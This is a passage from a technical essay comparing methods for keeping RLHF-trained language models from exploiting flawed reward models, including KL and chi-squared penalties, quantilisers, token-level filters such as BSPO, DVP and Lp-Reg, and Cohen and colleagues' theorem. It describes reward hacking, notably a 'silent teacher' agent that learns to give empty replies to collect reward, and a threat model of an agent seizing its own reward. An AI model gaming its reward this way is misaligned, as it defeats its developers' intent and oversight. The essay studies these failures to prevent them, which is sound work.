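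The divergence of such a policy from the reference model is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats for q = 0.01. A KL limit of 4.6 nats would let a policy write the same nonsense 38% of the time, because the limit bounds only the average of log ρ, not individual ratios.

A quantiliser needs no training, because one can approximate it by sampling many responses from the reference model and choosing at random among the best 1%. Sampling 100 responses and returning the highest-scoring one also keeps every ratio at or below 100, though generating each reply takes 100 times as much compute.

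The limit on harm is only useful if the reference model rarely does harm. *when to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may forget some failures when they write a reward, but should not forget mistakes they often make themselves. The assumption is weaker for long responses. In the earlier example, about one in a thousand 1,000-token responses becomes incoherent, and a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could raise that share to 10%. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it is under the reference model.

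### A limit that makes things worse

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any set of responses. A limit of 0.1 on this distance leaves at least 90% of the reference model's behaviour in place. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in Theorem 2 of *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that under such a limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability.

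Moving 10% of the probability uses the same amount of total variation wherever it goes. The best policy therefore takes it from the lowest-scoring responses and gives it all to the highest-scoring one. If that response is a meaningless string, it gets the 10% whether the reference model would write it once in a million times or once in 10¹⁰⁰. This happens even if the string scores only 0.001 points higher than the next-best response. If total variation were penalised with weight β instead of limited, the policy in the two-group example would switch entirely to nonsense as soon as Δ exceeded β.

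Cohen and colleagues consider KL safer because it prevents the policy from producing anything to which the reference model gives zero probability, although a softmax model gives every string some probability. KL also penalises the policy more for producing strings that are rarer under the reference model, which total variation does not. Their main theorem, discussed later, concerns reference models that only imitate a trusted policy.

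### The cost to good but rare answers

We can compare steeper penalties and caps directly on a made-up prompt. The reference model gives ordinary answers with reward 0 about 99% of the time, good answers with reward 2 about 1% of the time, and nonsense one time in a million. The reward model gives the nonsense a score of 3.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
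| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 11.2% | 88.6% | 0.25% |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.1 | 79.2% | 20.8% | 0.003% |
| χ² penalty, β = 0.02 | 0% | 99.98% | 0.015% |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Total variation at most 0.1 | 89% | 1% | 10% |

A larger β makes the KL penalty much safer, but both the chi-squared penalty at β = 0.02 and the quantiliser produce more good answers and less nonsense.

If the last column were an excellent answer that really deserved a reward of 3, every number would stay the same. The chi-squared penalty and the quantiliser use only an answer's reward and its reference probability, so they would limit the best answer to about one reply in 10,000. They also don't correct the imbalance that PM was meant to remove. Among answers with equal rewards, the chi-squared penalty keeps the reference model's proportions, just as KL does.

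A cap on the probability ratio is more restrictive for long replies. If a better style makes each token 1.1 times as likely as under the reference model, a 100-token reply becomes about 14,000 times as likely, far above a cap of 100, although no single token's probability changes much. A quantiliser would need a q of about 1 in 22,000 to reach even the 10 nats of KL divergence that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for 24-token continuations. Nonsense with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference model could then make up 2.2% of its output.

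## What happens when the restriction is applied token by token?

A threshold on a whole response's probability under the reference model gets harder to pass as the response gets longer. A per-token threshold avoids this because it is equally strict at every position. It can also be checked during generation, so a bad token can be blocked or given a lower value without penalising the rest of the response.

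Small probabilities still add up over a long reply. If the tokens below a threshold have a combined probability of 0.1% at each step, a 500-token reply will contain at least one of them 39% of the time, even when the reply is sampled from the model that sets the threshold. A rule that rejected every such reply would reject a lot of ordinary text.

The token-level methods differ most in which model's probabilities they compare with the threshold. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses a model of the text in the reward model's training data. Conditional preference matching uses the frozen reference model. Two other methods use the policy's own current probabilities. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dynamic vocabulary pruning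 (DVP), and *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes low-probability regularisation (Lp-Reg).

| Method | Source of the probabilities | Threshold for a token | Effect on tokens below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSPO | Model of the reward data | 0.0001 | Very low estimated value |
| Conditional PM | Frozen reference model | 0.1 to 0.5, apparently per token | Ordinary KL penalty |
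| DVP | The policy | 0.0000023 times the top token's probability | Removed from sampling and training |
| Lp-Reg | The policy | 0.02 times the top token's probability | Left out of the protection given to rare tokens |

Only BSPO and conditional PM constrain the policy with something that stays fixed during training. DVP and Lp-Reg use a min-p threshold, which drops tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. When the probabilities come from the policy, its most likely token always passes. Suppose training has gone wrong and the policy now gives a junk token 95% of the probability and a sensible word 1%. With a fraction of 0.02, the threshold is 1.9%, so the filter keeps the junk token and drops the sensible word.

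### Staying within the reward model's data

Reward scores are least reliable on text unlike the reward data, so Dai and colleagues train the reward model to recognise such text as well. A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer, which predicts the next token, has been replaced with one that outputs a score. They keep both layers and train with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons plus 0.01 times a next-token prediction loss on the same data. The combined model predicts preferences about as well as an ordinary reward model, and it also outputs a distribution b(a|s), the probability that token a would follow text s in the reward data.

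In the theory, a token is unsupported if b gives it a probability of zero. A softmax model never does, so the experiments count a token as unsupported if its probability is 0.0001 or less.

BSPO then changes how PPO estimates the value of a partly written reply. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. The critic's training target is normally the reward at the next step plus its estimate for the text one token later. In BSPO, if the last token was unsupported, the target is −15 instead, however the reward model scores the finished reply. This value must be lower than any real reward. In one set of tests where the lowest reward was −10, values from −10 to −25 gave similar results.

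The low value spreads back because the value of a piece of text is an average over what the policy might write next. Suppose that the policy chooses an unsupported token 10% of the time, and that all its other choices lead to replies worth 2 points. The value at that point is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−15) = 0.3.

The unsupported token is 15.3 points worse than average and the others are 1.7 points better, so training moves probability away from it. Any choice one token earlier that leads to this point is worth 0.3 instead of 2, so the policy learns to avoid that choice too. Once the policy stops choosing the unsupported token, the earlier choice is worth 2 again and is no longer penalised.

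PPO may not pass on the full penalty, however. Its usual estimate of how good a choice was combines the critic's predictions with the reward that the finished reply actually received, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. The published pseudocode for BSPO changes the critic's targets but leaves the final reward alone. Take a reply with an expected reward of 2 that contains a run of m unsupported tokens, returns to normal text and does score 2. Ignoring discounting, the estimate for the first unsupported token is then

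−17 · (1 − λᵐ).

With λ = 0.95, a common setting, a single unsupported token gets a penalty of only −0.85, while the start of a run of 50 such tokens gets −15.7. This pattern is sensible for catching gibberish, but training would still encourage a single unsupported token that raises the reward model's score by more than about 0.9 points. At λ = 1, the penalty would disappear.

### What BSPO guarantees

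Dai and colleagues prove that BSPO's value estimates converge to a unique solution, in which every unsupported token has the lowest possible value and no supported token is overvalued. For a policy that writes only supported tokens, the estimates for those tokens are the same as the ordinary ones. So BSPO, unlike a KL penalty, doesn't penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model within the supported region. They also prove (Theorem 3) that repeated updates keep improving the policy until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

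The proof assumes exact values and an update that always picks the token with the highest value. The policy it converges to gives one fixed response to each prompt, which brings back the collapse that the KL penalty helps to prevent. The published algorithm still includes an ordinary KL penalty, which would counteract this collapse, and a softmax policy can only approach a policy that always gives the same response.

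The more important limitation for meaningless responses is that the theorem protects only against errors outside the support. If the reward model gives its highest score to a meaningless string made entirely of supported tokens, that string is the optimum. This can happen with a threshold of 0.0001, which nearly 10,000 tokens could pass at a single step. Dai and colleagues also point out that a prompt unlike those in the reward data may have no supported replies.

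### How BSPO compares with other training

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Dai and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter reward model label 30,000 comparisons. They used these to train smaller reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, then trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, against each one. They compared BSPO with PPO without a penalty, PPO with a KL penalty, a version of PPO that stops the reward from rising past a set point, and two ways of combining four reward models.

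With BSPO, the large model's score rose along with the small model's at all three sizes, whereas with most of the other methods it eventually fell. In a comparison with several KL penalty weights, the KL-trained policies improved reliably only while they stayed close to the starting model, but BSPO continued to improve at larger divergences. These results are shown as curves without numbers, so it is hard to say how much better BSPO was than a well-chosen KL penalty.

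The researchers also checked whether unsupported tokens mark where the reward model fails. They collected replies written during PPO training and paired each with the starting model's reply to the same prompt. In three runs, the small reward model agreed with the large one on 72% to 76% of pairs when the PPO replies had only supported tokens, and on 58% to 62% when they included unsupported ones. Part of this gap may come from timing, because unsupported replies became more common later in training. By then the policy had learned to exploit the small model, which could make that model's judgements worse on supported replies too. Comparing the two groups at the same point in training would show whether the gap remains without the difference in timing.

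In another test, GPT-4o replaced the large reward model as the judge of the replies. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the original Alpaca-7B.

| Training | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a KL penalty | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

BSPO's final policy also beat the final PPO policy 63% of the time. This is the best evidence that its gains were real and not an artefact of using one reward model to check another. But the test left out PPO with a KL penalty, the most important comparison for anyone deciding whether to replace that method with BSPO.

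Dai and colleagues measured strange text directly by counting the unsupported tokens in each reply. The count rose sharply when the other methods began to over-optimise but stayed low with BSPO, as we would expect, since BSPO penalises exactly those tokens. This shows that the penalty works as intended, but an unsupported token can be an unusual word in a good answer, and a reply without any can still be nonsense. The policy also sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training, which makes improbable tokens more common. A token 100,000 times less likely than the top one at a temperature of 1 is only about 15,000 times less likely at 1.2. The count for the other methods might therefore have risen less at a temperature of 1.

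Thresholds from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked well. Learning was slower at 0.001, probably because the rule restricted acceptable tokens, and at 0.0000001, probably because it missed bad ones.

### Removing the tail to keep training stable

DVP addresses a numerical problem. Large training runs usually generate text with one program and update the model with another. The first is built for speed and often stores numbers less precisely, so the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same model. The model is then trained on text from a slightly different policy, and the errors can build up until training collapses.

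Li and colleagues model the difference as a small error in each logit, of at most e. The log-probability of a token with probability p then differs between the programs by at most about

2e · (1 − p).

If e is 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 99% and nearly 0.02 for a very rare one. They also show that the rare tokens that get sampled have, on average, a higher probability in the sampler than in the trainer, because a rare token is more likely to be sampled when the sampler overestimates its probability.

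The remedy removes every token whose probability is less than e⁻¹³ (about 0.0000023) times the top token's. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1. In practice, the software sets each removed token's logit to −50 before applying the softmax, which leaves the token a probability of around 10⁻²², too small to matter in sampling.

The error formula gives no reason to put the cut at e⁻¹³. Tokens with probabilities of one in a thousand and one in ten million have almost the same limit, since 1 − p is close to 1 for both. Even a token with a probability of 50% has a limit that is half the maximum. The choice of threshold therefore depends on experiments, or on errors in the extreme tail being larger than this error model assumes.

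Li and colleagues also bound how much the removal can change the average reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the change is at most T·(1 − Z_min), where T is the length of the response and Z_min is the smallest value of Z at any step. They say Z is effectively 1 in nearly all contexts, but the bound depends on the context where Z is smallest. Their responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long. At that length, the bound guarantees a change below 0.01 only if the combined probability of the removed tokens never exceeds about six in ten million at any step.

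The experiments used DVP to train Qwen3-14B-Base on maths problems whose answers could be checked automatically. The base algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. Without a correction, the difference between the two programs grew rapidly and training collapsed early, but training with DVP stayed stable. The highest score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, came from combining DVP with a rule that discards tokens on which the programs disagree too much. It was 26.55% above the best score of uncorrected RLOO, but we can't tell from this result how much DVP would gain alone.

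The experiment measured the mismatch and the accuracy, not whether the text made sense. The filter would also remove little nonsense. Both junk tokens in the first section's example, with probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, would pass. DVP does stop the policy from sampling the most improbable tokens and being rewarded for them. Without it, if the tokens below the cut had a combined probability of one in a million at each step, about 1.6% of full-length responses would contain at least one.

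### Why the trainer needs the same mask as the sampler

A token filter has to apply in training as well as in sampling. If the sampler removes some tokens and rescales the rest, it samples a remaining token a with probability π(a)/Z, where Z is the total probability of the tokens it kept. A trainer without the filter would calculate π(a), which is Z times the sampler's value. If Z is 0.999 at every token, the trainer's probability for a 1,000-token response would be 0.37 times the sampler's. That gap would be counted as a change in the policy, even though it came entirely from the filter.

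A mismatch also affects the direction of learning. The trainer raises or lowers the log-probability of each sampled token according to its advantage, the amount by which the reward beat expectations. When sampler and trainer use the same distribution, the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, so adding a constant to every advantage has no effect on average. With the filter only in the sampler, the average is instead

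E[∇ log π(a)] = ∇ log Z.

If the advantages at some step average c, the training gradient therefore includes an extra term, c·∇ log Z. This term moves probability towards the tokens the filter keeps when c is positive, and towards the tokens it removes when c is negative. The sampler never picks the removed tokens, so a low reward can't correct the mistake until one of them rises above the threshold. A mismatched filter could thus make junk tokens more likely, and the model could produce them if it is deployed without the filter.

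The opposite mismatch, where only the trainer has the filter, fails immediately. The policy can write a token to which the trainer gives almost no probability, and the logarithm becomes a huge negative number.

Li and colleagues apply the filter in both the sampler and the trainer, and treat the set of remaining tokens as fixed when they calculate the gradient. Because the two programs compute their own probabilities, the sets can still differ for tokens close to the threshold. If the sampler samples a token that the trainer has removed, the response gets a weight of zero. They also discard any response in which at least one token is less than one ten-thousandth as likely in the trainer as in the sampler, and they apply this rule to every method they compare.

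Even training with a matching filter doesn't teach the policy to avoid the removed tokens. Their logits are fixed at −50 during training, so they receive no direct gradient, whereas ordinary training lowers a token's logit a little whenever it raises another token's probability. The removed tokens' unfiltered probabilities can also drift as the rest of the model changes. Anyone who trains with the filter should therefore keep it in deployment or check what the model writes without it.

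### Protecting rare but useful tokens

Lp-Reg addresses the opposite concern, that training removes too many improbable tokens. Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind χPO, studied words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Under ordinary GRPO, the policy gradually stopped using these words except where it already gave them high probability. An entropy bonus preserved improbable tokens but also increased the use of words irrelevant to the problem, such as "cost" and "fine".

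The researchers found that, among improbable tokens, the useful words had a higher average probability than the irrelevant ones throughout training. Lp-Reg therefore makes a copy of the policy's distribution, filters out the tokens whose probability is below 0.02 times the top token's, and penalises the policy for moving away from this filtered copy. The penalty applies only when the sampled token is among the least probable 1% in the batch (0.5% for the larger model), passes the filter, and belongs to a response with a negative advantage.

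The penalty is the forward KL divergence from the filtered copy to the policy. If Z is again the total probability of the tokens that pass, and the copy comes from the current policy, it simplifies to

KL = Σ (π/Z) · log(1/Z) = −log Z.

Lowering this penalty takes probability away from the filtered tokens. The remaining tokens gain in proportion to the probability they already have, so a rare word gains very little. If Z is 0.95 and "wait" has a probability of 1%, the penalty pushes the logit of "wait" up by about 0.0005, while an advantage of −1 pushes it down by 0.99. When the copy comes from the current policy, as in the most successful experiments, Lp-Reg's immediate effect is therefore to suppress noise much more than to protect "wait". Huang and colleagues found that such words stayed more common than under GRPO, but the penalty may have helped mostly by keeping noise out of the rest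 of the text.

The table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems. The third row is for a method that updates the policy only at the 20% of tokens where it is most uncertain. This method has two versions, and the row shows the better one for each model.

| Training | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.4% | 48.6% |
| GRPO with an entropy bonus | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| Updates at uncertain tokens only | 57.5% | 51.5% |
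| Lp-Reg | 60.2% | 52.5% |

Each figure is the best score reached during training, so differences of one or two points are partly luck. When Lp-Reg learned from text written by a slightly older copy of the policy, it scored lower than some of the alternatives on both models. The more striking result is that training the 32-billion-parameter model continued for 3,000 steps (about 81,000 GPU-hours) without collapsing.

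Removing the filter made training collapse and entropy rise sharply. This is closer to evidence about nonsense than the accuracy figures are, because Huang and colleagues found stray line breaks and bits of formatting among the tokens in the extreme tail. But the description of this test suggests that tokens below the threshold also stopped contributing to the updates. If so, the collapse could equally be explained by the policy no longer learning to avoid noise that led to wrong answers.

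Lp-Reg doesn't prevent the policy from generating the filtered tokens during training. If a filtered token appears in a response with a correct answer, the ordinary update makes that token more likely, and the penalty doesn't apply because the advantage is positive.

### Gibberish in rewarded answers

A correct final answer can reinforce junk in this way in any training that gives every token in a response the same credit. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, describe a training run where the effect could be large. ZAYA1-8B is a reasoning model from the company Zyphra, and its reinforcement learning used no KL penalty in the reward. For most of the training, a program checked the answers and gave a reward of 0 or 1. The model wrote 16 responses to each problem, and the advantage of each was

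(reward − average reward) / average reward.

If only one response in 16 is correct, its advantage is 15, and each of the others gets −1. A meaningless token that happens to be in the correct response receives the same large boost as the reasoning that solved the problem. If the token has no effect on correctness, the boosts and penalties cancel on average. But a rare token may appear only once in thousands of responses, so whether its probability first rises or falls is a matter of chance. If it rises, the policy writes the token more often, and without a KL penalty the reward has no term that moves the policy back towards the starting model. A min-p filter in the sampler would prevent this from starting for any token below the threshold, but it would not stop a meaningless token that has already become common.

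The training did limit how far the policy could move in one go, by ignoring tokens for which the estimated total variation between the recent and current policies exceeded 0.1. If that estimate is the change in the sampled token's probability, as the method's name suggests, a junk token's probability could rise from one in a million to 5% without reaching the limit. The limit also doesn't stop slow drift, because the comparison is with a recent copy of the policy.

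Washbourne and colleagues dropped the KL term after stress tests in which responses kept getting longer without earning more reward. In those tests, the term compared the current policy with the older copies that had written the text, not with a frozen reference model. On text from an older copy, the sampled log ratio is negative on average, so subtracting it adds to the reward. At an average of −0.001 nats per token and a penalty weight of 0.1, a 50,000-token response would gain 5 points, compared with 1 point for a correct answer. The failure is a reason to be careful when estimating KL on old text, but it isn't evidence against a correctly calculated penalty.

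The team monitored the text for signs of trouble instead of applying a penalty. One measure was the share of tokens with ID numbers in the top 10% of the model's vocabulary, which tend to be rarely used. They used this share only as an early warning of gibberish and didn't change the reward. They report that a rise often came before other signs of failure. The measure takes little compute, and it can't drift along with the policy because it doesn't depend on any model's probabilities. But it is crude, since an uncommon token can be a legitimate technical term, and it would miss common tokens in a random order.

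A second check looked for repetition by compressing each section of a response. If any section shrank to less than 5% of its original size, the response got no reward, even if the final answer was correct. All the token thresholds would miss this repetition because repeated text is easy to predict, so it passes a filter based on the policy, the reference model or the reward data.

Washbourne and colleagues reduced the mismatch between sampler and trainer without removing any tokens. They used more precise arithmetic for the most sensitive calculations in both programs. Because ZAYA1-8B sends each token through one of several sub-networks, they also had the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of sub-network. The remaining KL divergence between the two programs was 0.00013 in a test on 4,000-token responses. The same approach would work for a token filter. The sampler could record which tokens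 it kept, and the trainer could use that record instead of recalculating the set.

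## When is reference probability a poor test of meaning?

Thresholds, steeper penalties and caps all treat text with a high reference probability as meaningful and text with a low one as suspect. But a good answer can have a tiny probability because it is long or tells the reader something new, and a bad reply can have a high probability because it follows a simple pattern.

### Long answers and empty ones

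A sound answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If the reference model gives an empty reply once in a million times, that reply is more than 10⁵⁴ times as likely as the sound answer. As with the two junk tokens in the first section, any probability threshold low enough to include the sound answer also includes the empty reply and short stock phrases like "I don't know".

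Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explain how the problem arises in translation models. A model stops writing by producing a special end token, so the probability of that token at the first step is the probability of an empty output. For the 200-token answer to be more probable than an empty output, the model would have to give the end token a probability below 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ at the first step, which would require estimating how improbable the whole answer is before writing any of it. A neural model needs only one choice, the end token, to produce an empty translation. Older translation systems didn't have this problem. In IBM Model 3, for example, an empty translation required a separate and usually improbable choice for every word of the source sentence, as *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points out.

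*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) measured how often a translation model's most likely output is empty. It used a search guaranteed to find that output. The search drops a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one, which is safe because adding tokens can only lower the probability. The most likely German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. A larger and more carefully tuned model reduced the overall figure to 25.8%. The usual search, which keeps only ten candidates at a time, never returned an empty translation, but only because it often failed to find the most likely output.

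These were small translation models, and a current language model may well give the end token a much lower probability. But even a perfect model of human writing would give any particular long answer a tiny probability, because a person could have written it in many other ways.

### Dividing by length

The usual fix is length normalisation, which divides a text's log-probability by its number of tokens. Setting a threshold on the result is equivalent to setting one on perplexity under the reference model. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.5 for the 200-token answer. The empty reply is a single token with a probability of one in a million, so it scores one in a million and fails the threshold.

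When Stahlberg and Byrne applied length normalisation to the shorter sentences in their test set, the most likely translations went from 74% of the correct length to 103%, but they were still slightly worse than those from the ordinary ten-candidate search without normalisation. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that dividing by length corrects the length but not the model. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source didn't correct the model either, as many of the most likely ones were still less than half as long as the source. Likelier translations can also be worse for reasons other than length, according to the review of earlier work in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020).

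Averaging creates a new problem, because a long stretch of predictable text can offset a short stretch of junk. Suppose that an answer has 200 tokens, of which 190 have a probability of 0.5 each and ten are junk with a probability of one in a million each. The geometric mean is 0.26. A clean answer on a less predictable subject might have a mean of 0.25, so a threshold that admits the clean answer also admits the one containing junk.

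A threshold on each token would catch the ten junk tokens, but it can also reject meaningful text whose content can't be guessed in advance. If someone asks for a random eight-digit number, a perfect reference model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Every digit then fails a threshold of 0.3, one of the values Xiao and colleagues used for conditional preference matching, while a refusal might pass. Names, dates and the rare words that open a new line of reasoning can fail for the same reason. A threshold can't distinguish such tokens from noise, even though improbable tokens carry most of the information in a text.

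### Why a careful predictor leaves room for bad behaviour

The main theorem by Cohen and colleagues concerns the opposite error, in which the reference model gives high probability to something no sensible person would write. They start from the fact that a reference model only approximates the people whose text it learned from. Training makes KL(people‖model) small, which ensures that the model gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but puts very little limit on the model doing things people never would.

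Keeping a policy close to the model doesn't keep it close to people. Suppose people never do something that the model does once in a thousand times. KL(people‖model) is then only 0.001 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from people.

Cohen and colleagues show that the problem would remain even with an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction. Its prediction is a weighted average over every computer program that could be producing the observed actions. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more, and Bayes' rule updates the weights after each action. No computer can run this exactly.

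Theorem 1 is about what happens after an event E that has never occurred before. Pick any level of reward short of the maximum. The theorem states that some policy exceeds it and that, over the whole of its remaining life, this policy has a divergence from the predictor of at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(u) + d bits.

K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, U is the reward function, and the number u sets how much reward to aim for. The constant d accounts for the code for planning ahead. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

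The proof takes any program that might explain people's behaviour and writes a second version of it. The second version does the same as the original until E happens, then switches to pursuing reward. The switch adds at most Δ bits of code, so the second version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until E happens the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. Doing this for every program gives the switching versions a total weight of at least 2^(−Δ). After E, every sequence of actions a therefore satisfies

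π_ref(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π_max(a),

where π_max is the reward-seeking policy. The log ratio between the two policies can never exceed Δ bits, so neither can its average, the KL divergence.

If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats. This is a lot for one short reply, but the policy incurs it only once, so over a million tokens it averages about 0.0007 nats per token. Until E occurs, the policy can imitate the reference model without adding any KL divergence.

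The amount of training data doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. An event can be as simple as reaching step one trillion, which takes only a few symbols to describe and can't have happened before.

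How much this matters for real models is debatable. The proof assumes that the reference model is a weighted average over all programs, but real reference models are neural networks. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalise well because they too favour something like short programs, but this analogy doesn't extend the proof to them. The theorem also shows only that a suitable policy exists, and such a policy needn't write gibberish. Cohen and colleagues are mainly worried about a capable agent that takes control of its own reward, which it could do in fluent prose.

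### The silent teacher

To look for the same pattern in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, played the student and also served as the reference model for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

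They first tried the usual RLHF method, a fixed KL penalty per token, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a limit into the policy network, capping the teacher's total KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. One of the network's outputs sets how much of the remaining allowance to use on the next token.

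The reward was flawed because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a conversation could fit more exchanges if they were short. If a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and a friendly one takes 40, a conversation that fits 32 silent exchanges, worth 16 points, fits only 6 friendly ones, worth at most 6.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies, and the student gave empty replies in return. The teacher also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more exchanges. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it used almost all of it to move towards silence and partly succeeded. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty replies. Later ones added very little, much as the policy in the theorem incurs a KL penalty only once, when it switches.

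Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total divergence budgets. Although this halved the divergence allowed per token, the proportion of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of each conversation came after the switch. They advise practitioners to consider the total divergence rather than the average per token, which can look harmless even when a conversation has gone completely wrong.

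GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher in each pair.

| Comparison | Chosen as better | Chosen as more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat teacher against untrained Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against untrained Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20-nat teacher against 10-nat teacher | 17.7% | 14.3% |

GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards, but it doesn't take a strong one to notice that a teacher has stopped talking.

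The experiment supports only part of the theory. In the theorem, the high-reward policy is simple because a short program can search for it. Silence is simple for a reason unrelated to its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say they haven't verified this step. No unprecedented event triggered the change either. They acknowledge in their abstract that present systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. The evidence comes from one scenario and seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned to collect too little reward. The reward was a sentiment classifier, not a model trained on human comparisons.

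They also argue that Mixtral overestimates how often people behave like this. They doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data (the ratio for 10 nats) has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who has just written "I didn't want to bother you". Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't check the data, which could contain broken transcripts and blank templates.

### Why a threshold would miss the silence

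The reference model's parameters stay frozen during training, but its probabilities depend on the text so far. After several blank lines from the teacher, another blank line is a sensible prediction. The numbers below are made up to show the effect.

| Teacher's turn | Reference probability of saying nothing | Cost of silence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 4.6 |
| Second | 10% | 2.3 |
| Third | 50% | 0.7 |
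| Fourth | 90% | 0.1 |
| Each of the next 28 | 99% | 0.01 |

A teacher who never speaks has a total KL divergence of 8 nats from the reference model, nearly all of it from the first two turns. The real figure was higher, since 10 nats didn't guarantee silence. Every silent turn would pass a threshold of 0.0001 per token, which BSPO used with its own model of the reward data. With a threshold of 0.3, the first two turns fail and the remaining 30 pass. Under conditional preference matching, the two that fail get an ordinary KL penalty totalling 6.9 nats.

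Once silence has 99% of the probability, all the words that could begin a real reply share the other 1%. None of them can pass a threshold of 0.1, or a min-p threshold of 0.02 times the top token's probability, so a hard ban on tokens below either threshold would stop the teacher from speaking again. Applying the ban from the first turn at a threshold of 0.3 would prevent the silence, but it would also leave at most three tokens that could begin a reply.

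Setting the threshold on total probability or on the per-token average does no better. The silent conversation has a total probability of about 1 in 3,000, while 100 tokens of normal teaching at one nat each have a probability of around 10⁻⁴³. Dividing by length doesn't reverse the order, because silence is also far more predictable per token. Capping the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's over the whole conversation would help. With a cap of 100, for example, the policy could stay silent in at most about 3% of conversations, however high the reward.

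In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier fail. Defences against adversarial examples sometimes examine an image at several scales. The commenter suggests doing the same with text, by checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal as well as checking each token. "The teacher said nothing 32 times" would be an odd summary, even though almost every token in the conversation was likely. The commenter adds that someone would have to test whether summaries of bad conversations get low probabilities.

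### A reference model that assumes the worst

The weighted average causes the problem in Theorem 1. If a few plausible explanations of people's behaviour allow an action, the average allows it too. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average with a minimum, using an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

The imitator copies a trusted person, the demonstrator. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by how well they explain the data so far and how simple they are. It shortlists a model if the model's weight is at least a fraction η of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

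Here is a made-up case with three models on the shortlist.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Equal-weight average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | 90% | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| Ask a question | 10% | 15% | 29% | 18% | 10% |
| Say nothing | 0% | 5% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask the demonstrator for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

The penalty for a policy that says nothing is 3.9 nats under the average but infinite under the minimum, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the demonstrator saying nothing. With softmax models, the penalty under the minimum would be large but finite, such as 20.7 nats if model A gave silence a probability of one in a billion.

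Let ν be the pessimistic imitator and μ the true demonstrator. If μ is on the shortlist, the minimum can't be higher than the demonstrator's own probability, so ν(a) ≤ μ(a) for every action a. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, and therefore

KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ).

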